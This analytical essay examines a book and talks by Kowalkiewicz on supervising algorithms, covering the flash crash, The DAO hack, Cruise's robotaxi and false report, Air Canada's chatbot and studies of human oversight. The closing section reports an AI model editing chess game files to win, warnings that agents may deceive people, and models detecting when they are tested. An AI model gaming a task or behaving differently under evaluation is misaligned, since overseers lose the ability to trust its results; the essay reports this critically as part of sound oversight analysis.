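The seller and the exchange both objected to the regulators' emphasis on the large order. Waddell & Reed said in a statement, reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, that the market normally absorbs trades of this size easily. The CME pointed out, in a reply on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the firm was selling.

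These percentages are a weak defence. The program targeted 9 per cent, so that figure would have been about the same in a calm market or a collapsing one. Daily volume counts a contract again every time it changes hands, which makes the order's share look smaller. The order was enormous compared with what buyers could hold, which is a better measure. The CME's stronger argument was that the market was already falling before the order arrived, which the regulators accepted.

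Kirilenko and colleagues add that the high-frequency traders did not significantly change their behaviour as prices fell. The relationship between their holdings and price movements was about the same as on the previous three days, whereas the relationship changed for market makers. So the market could apparently crash without the fastest programs malfunctioning. But the study does not establish cause and effect, and it covers only completed trades, not orders that traders withdrew. The regulators also based part of their account on an early version of the study, so it does not independently support them.

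Aldrich and colleagues provide a more independent check, because they bought the exchange's own millisecond data and studied waiting orders as well as trades. They tested the US government's later accusation that Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, had contributed to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders without intending them to be filled. Sell orders did build up in the hour before the crash, at prices too far from the market to be filled soon, but such build-ups had little or no effect on later prices. They conclude that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused the crash and that the regulators' explanation fits the data.

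Nobody outside the firms knows the trading programs' rules, so some programs may have been reacting to those distant orders. Sources also disagree about the big seller's orders. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never placed orders for immediate execution, while Menkveld and Yueshen, whom Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its orders were of that kind.

Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the pause ended the crash. Reports of trades in a large index fund had been arriving later and later since the fall began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the reports to be labelled late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell old prices from new ones. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and say the pause may have been necessary for the delays to clear.

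The same paper tests the interaction with a simulation. Crashes became more likely as the number of fast traders who use up the available orders increased relative to slower investors who trade on what shares are worth. The authors do not claim that only their model would fit. In it, the crash is a little like the case of the two Amazon sellers, because the danger depends on the mix of rules in the market, not on a mistake in any one rule.

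### The fund run by code

The investment fund without employees that Kowalkiewicz describes is almost certainly The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), which launched in April 2016. He was talking about venture capital funds, and later in the same conversation he mentioned autonomous organisations of this type. The DAO fits every part of his description except the amount stolen.

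It ran on Ethereum, a shared digital ledger that can also run programs. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on what to fund. Morris (2016), in *Leaderless, Blockchain-Based Venture Capital Fund Raises $100 Million, And Counting*, reported that people were promoting it as a model for a new kind of organisation. Reason (2016) wrote that it was supposed to be "bound by code", and that the code was broken.

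The flaw was in the order of the steps for taking money out:

1. Check how much the investor is owed.
2. Send the money.
3. Reduce the investor's balance.

On Ethereum the recipient can be another program, which runs as soon as money arrives. The attacker wrote one that immediately requested another withdrawal. Since the fund had not reached the third step, its records still showed the full balance, and it paid again. An investor with 10 ether could take 10, then another 10, and so on. Swapping the last two steps would have prevented this.

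As on Amazon, two programs followed their rules and produced a result that one side's owners had not foreseen, but here the attacker had foreseen it. Testing a program only with honest customers will not reveal such a flaw, because an honest customer has no reason to ask for the money again halfway through a payment.

Kowalkiewicz's figure of $2 billion is far too high for the time. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, put the theft at more than $60 million, about a third of the fund's value. CyberCureME's *The DAO hack* gives the amount as 3.6 million ether, so each ether was worth roughly $17. The theft would have been worth $2 billion only at a price of about $556 per ether. Ether has since traded above that price, so he may have used a later rate, but he did not say so in the talk.

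The word "stolen" also omits that investors could later reclaim their money. The attacker had moved the ether into a second fund, where The DAO's rules kept it for several weeks, giving people time to argue about what to do. In July most of the Ethereum community adopted a change to the ledger that allowed these refunds. Others thought that a fund bound by code should stay bound by it, even after a theft, and kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic.

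## Supervision and responsibility: the author's lessons and the tests of them

Kowalkiewicz's lesson from failures such as that of The DAO, a fund its promoters wanted to run without employees, is that people should supervise algorithms. In the UNSW Centre for Ideas conversation, he said he would be the last person to let an AI algorithm be autonomous and would always push for a human in the loop, meaning that a person must review or approve what the algorithm does before it takes effect.

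### What Kowalkiewicz recommends

He also told the launch audience that people must at least keep control of the off switch, because technology can go wrong in ways nobody predicts. An off switch is a much weaker safeguard than review, since somebody has to notice the harm in time to stop it. In the flash crash, prices moved too fast for anyone to do that, and the exchange relied on an automatic pause.

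Kowalkiewicz allows exceptions. In *How AI Agents Will Change The Way We Work*, an episode of the podcast What's the BUZZ?, he said the human needs to stay in the loop "in most cases", and he praised spam filters, automatic braking and fraud detection for working so well that people no longer notice them. He pointed out that hardly anyone still searches their card transactions for fraud. Some algorithms, then, work very well without people watching them. For fraud detection, one likely reason is that a bank soon hears about the frauds its program missed and can usually refund the customer.

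Walsh read out two of the book's nine rules at the launch. Rule one is to automate "relentlessly but mindfully". Kowalkiewicz explained that this means working out what is valuable, preserving it and automating everything else. A university could automate enrolment and help with choosing courses, but should keep the conversations between people. The rule is sensible for a business with time to plan, but it would have helped Ofqual less, because the most valuable part of grading, an examiner's judgement of the pupil's own work, disappeared when the government cancelled the exams.

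Rule three is to empower people. Kowalkiewicz illustrated it with a family steel business north of Brisbane that bought laser scanners, augmented reality headsets and cutting robots without dismissing anyone. Its welders learned digital design, and he said they were good at it because they understood the steel. A supervisor who knows the work is also more likely to notice when a program gets a situation wrong. But this is one success story, and he did not compare the firm with others that had tried the same thing.

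The book's conclusion is titled "Human Agency", according to its contents list. Kowalkiewicz told Walsh that in the book he says problems happen only if people relinquish their agency. This is true of the two Amazon sellers, who chose to let programs set their prices, but wrong about the people who suffered most in the other cases. The English pupils and Australian welfare recipients did not relinquish any agency, and Walsh had said earlier that evening that the pupils had no choice.

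Kowalkiewicz hopes public institutions will help people get agency back. He thinks digital corporations now set rules that governments should set, such as what content people see, and he hopes governments will agree on global rules that override them. He thought the US Congress's questioning of Mark Zuckerberg five or six years earlier was ridiculous, but he found its recent questions much better and was encouraged by developments in Europe. He was more cautious in Masters & Robots' *Digital Minions in Action*, an interview before a 2024 conference, where he said that regulation always arrives late and that teaching people how AI works matters more. Neither answer deals with Robodebt, where the government itself was the offender and had lawyers who understood the problem.

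### The driverless taxi and the police

At the launch, Kowalkiewicz showed a video of a police officer trying to stop a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi then drove off. Cruise said it was only moving to a safe place to stop. The police issued no citation, and Kowalkiewicz was not sure who would have received one.

California police can now cite autonomous vehicle companies for their vehicles' moving violations, according to *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The companies must also respond to calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the citations, called notices of noncompliance, would start on 1 July. The DMV investigates each notice and can restrict, suspend or revoke the manufacturer's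 permit if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem.

In a much worse incident on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi braked but ran her over and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. QUT's summary of the book says only that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian.

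Pulling over after a collision is usually right, but a human driver who had just run someone over would probably have got out to look before pulling over. This part of the story supports Kowalkiewicz, because the program applied a reasonable rule to a situation it had misread and nobody in the car could stop it.

On the morning after the crash, Cruise employees described it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. Cruise gave the regulator the full video that day, but its written report left out the dragging, as did the next report on 11 October. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report until 3 November, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement in which the regulator maintained that Cruise had known about the dragging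 all along.

Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million under that settlement in September 2024. Two months later it admitted filing a false report with intent to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 in exchange for deferred prosecution. California's utilities commission fined it another $112,500 over the alleged cover-up, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. These penalties total about $2.1 million, but the commercial damage was far greater. California withdrew the company's permit, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, as Newsday reported. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce.

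NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report regularly on its software updates, its cars' traffic violations and its safety measures. Through these reports, the regulator supervises the company more than the cars. This works only if the company reports truthfully, which Cruise had failed to do.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The Air Canada case involved much less money. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It also linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused the refund.

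In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was "in effect" suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called this a remarkable submission. Kowalkiewicz repeated Rivers's interpretation as if it were the airline's own claim.

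Rivers found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The award was compensation, though Walsh called it a fine at the launch.

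This case also had a human in the loop, but only after the event. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee read Moffatt's screenshot, admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. Moffatt still had to go to the tribunal to get any money. The employee had found the error easily, so more review would not have helped unless the reviewer could also approve a refund.

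### Whether a new category helps

Kowalkiewicz does not side with the airline. He told Walsh that the chatbot was obviously software that the business had released. He still thinks it is better to treat algorithms as a separate kind of economic actor than as humans, because doing so raises useful questions, such as how police should communicate with a driverless car.

This is reasonable as economics, because a company that sells to shopping bots has to study how the bots choose, regardless of who is liable for their purchases. But neither California nor the tribunal needed a new category to decide who was responsible. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools.

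Kowalkiewicz wants to avoid comparing algorithms with humans, but the comparison gives a clearer answer here. If an Air Canada employee had given Moffatt the same wrong advice at a ticket desk, few people would have expected the employee to pay. His own word "minion" also makes responsibility clear, because a minion has a master, while "economic actor" suggests something responsible for its own actions. Schneider Electric's *When AI algorithms become economic agents*, a description of a later podcast with him, promises to explain why leaders should treat AI as an economic agent and what that changes for accountability. For liability, the safest answer is that it changes nothing. Calling algorithms economic actors is harmless as a description of what they do in markets, but it gives firms an excuse when it is used to decide who pays.

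### Experiments on human review

Kowalkiewicz's supervision rule assumes that a person who reviews an algorithm's output will catch its mistakes, but a reviewer can miss mistakes and also overturn correct decisions. In the Masters & Robots interview, he estimated that systems such as robot vacuum cleaners and driverless cars work very well about 80 per cent of the time. Suppose an algorithm gets 80 of 100 decisions right. A reviewer who catches half of the 20 errors raises the total to 90, but wrongly overturning 10 of the correct decisions would cancel the gain. If the algorithm gets 98 right, the same reviewer catches one error, and wrongly overturning two correct decisions would make the result worse than no review.

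Experiments support the same conclusion. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people outperformed the AI, and to do worse when the AI outperformed people. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making decisions, as the work of Kowalkiewicz's supervisors would. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems in them are old, but better AI makes it harder for a reviewer to improve the result.

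Reviewers also tend to accept a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it, which researchers call automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent, so even they were wrong in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. The study had no readings without suggestions, so it cannot show how many of these cases were difficult in themselves.

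Education is Kowalkiewicz's main remedy. On What's the BUZZ? he also proposed stickers, modelled on nutrition labels, to warn users that a system contains generative AI. A 2025 trial in Pakistan is a fairly direct test of both ideas. Qazi and colleagues report it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically, and then had them diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The half who received sound advice scored 85 per cent on average, while the half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73 per cent. All the doctors knew that the advice came from an AI and had learned that it could be wrong, so they would have learned nothing new from a sticker. The trial was small, though, and it had no untrained group for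 comparison, so the training may still have reduced the damage.

Review has worked better in some real workplaces. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child welfare hotline in the United States whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. Having other information about each family probably helped them, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the radiologists also had the images.

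Another way to use reviewers is to focus their attention on the riskiest cases. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report on MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial with more than 105,000 women. AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read the riskiest. The radiologists still decided whom to call back. With this system they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two readers, and did 44 per cent less reading. The trial did not measure how often they corrected the AI, but it is good evidence that people and an algorithm can do better together when someone has designed and tested the division of work.

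### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and compared what they ask of people with the research on what people can do. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments permit a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees it.
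2. The evidence suggests that people mostly cannot do the overseeing that these policies expect.
3. The condition therefore gives little protection, but it makes the algorithm look acceptable.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the person at the end of the process instead of on those who chose the algorithm.

Robodebt illustrates the third step, because having an officer approve each averaged debt would have made the scheme look more careful without making it lawful. Green would put the burden on the agency instead, requiring it to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review both the justification and the evidence before the algorithm came into use.

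Staff in the hotline study did notice bad scores, which is one reply to Green. Crootof, Kaminski and Price offer another in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They share much of Green's scepticism but point out that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. A person can also explain a decision, slow down a process that is moving too fast or treat someone with dignity. They want lawmakers to say which of these jobs the person has and to design the system around it. This is useful advice, but it doesn't justify policies that rely on people to catch errors.

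*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) proposes that effective oversight requires a person with the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. Kowalkiewicz's advice mostly concerns understanding. Air Canada's employee understood the error but apparently lacked the power or the will to pay for it. The officials who misled others about Robodebt lacked the right intentions, which AI literacy would not have given them. Green's proposal has a similar weakness, because an agency that hides a scheme's central calculation from Cabinet could also hide it from the public.

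### Applying the lesson to AI agents

Since 2025 Kowalkiewicz has applied the lesson to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction. Breen reports that Kowalkiewicz told a security conference about an OpenAI model that researchers had asked to play chess. When the model was losing, it edited the game files to win. A supervisor who checked only the result would have missed this. Kowalkiewicz commented that the system did what people had asked, but in an unexpected way.

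According to ADAPT, he warned in another talk that year that agents may deceive people to achieve their aims, and called for transparency and "continuous human oversight". Masters & Robots' *How to Win When Machines Do the Heavy Lifting* previewed his October 2025 lecture with the same idea, that algorithms do the routine work while humans remain the managers. Continuous oversight is a demanding standard because agents are valuable for working faster and longer than people, and a person who checks every step gives up much of that benefit.

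Way We Do's *Meet the AI Minions* quotes a more practical suggestion from Kowalkiewicz, which is to start AI tools as interns, test them and promote them once they have proved their value. This saves effort because people can supervise a tool less as evidence of its value accumulates. But that evidence has to come from conditions similar to those in which the tool will work.

A program that works well alone may cause problems when it interacts with others, as the two Amazon bots did. Evaluators have found that AI models often suspect they are being tested, so good behaviour during an internship may not reliably predict behaviour afterwards.
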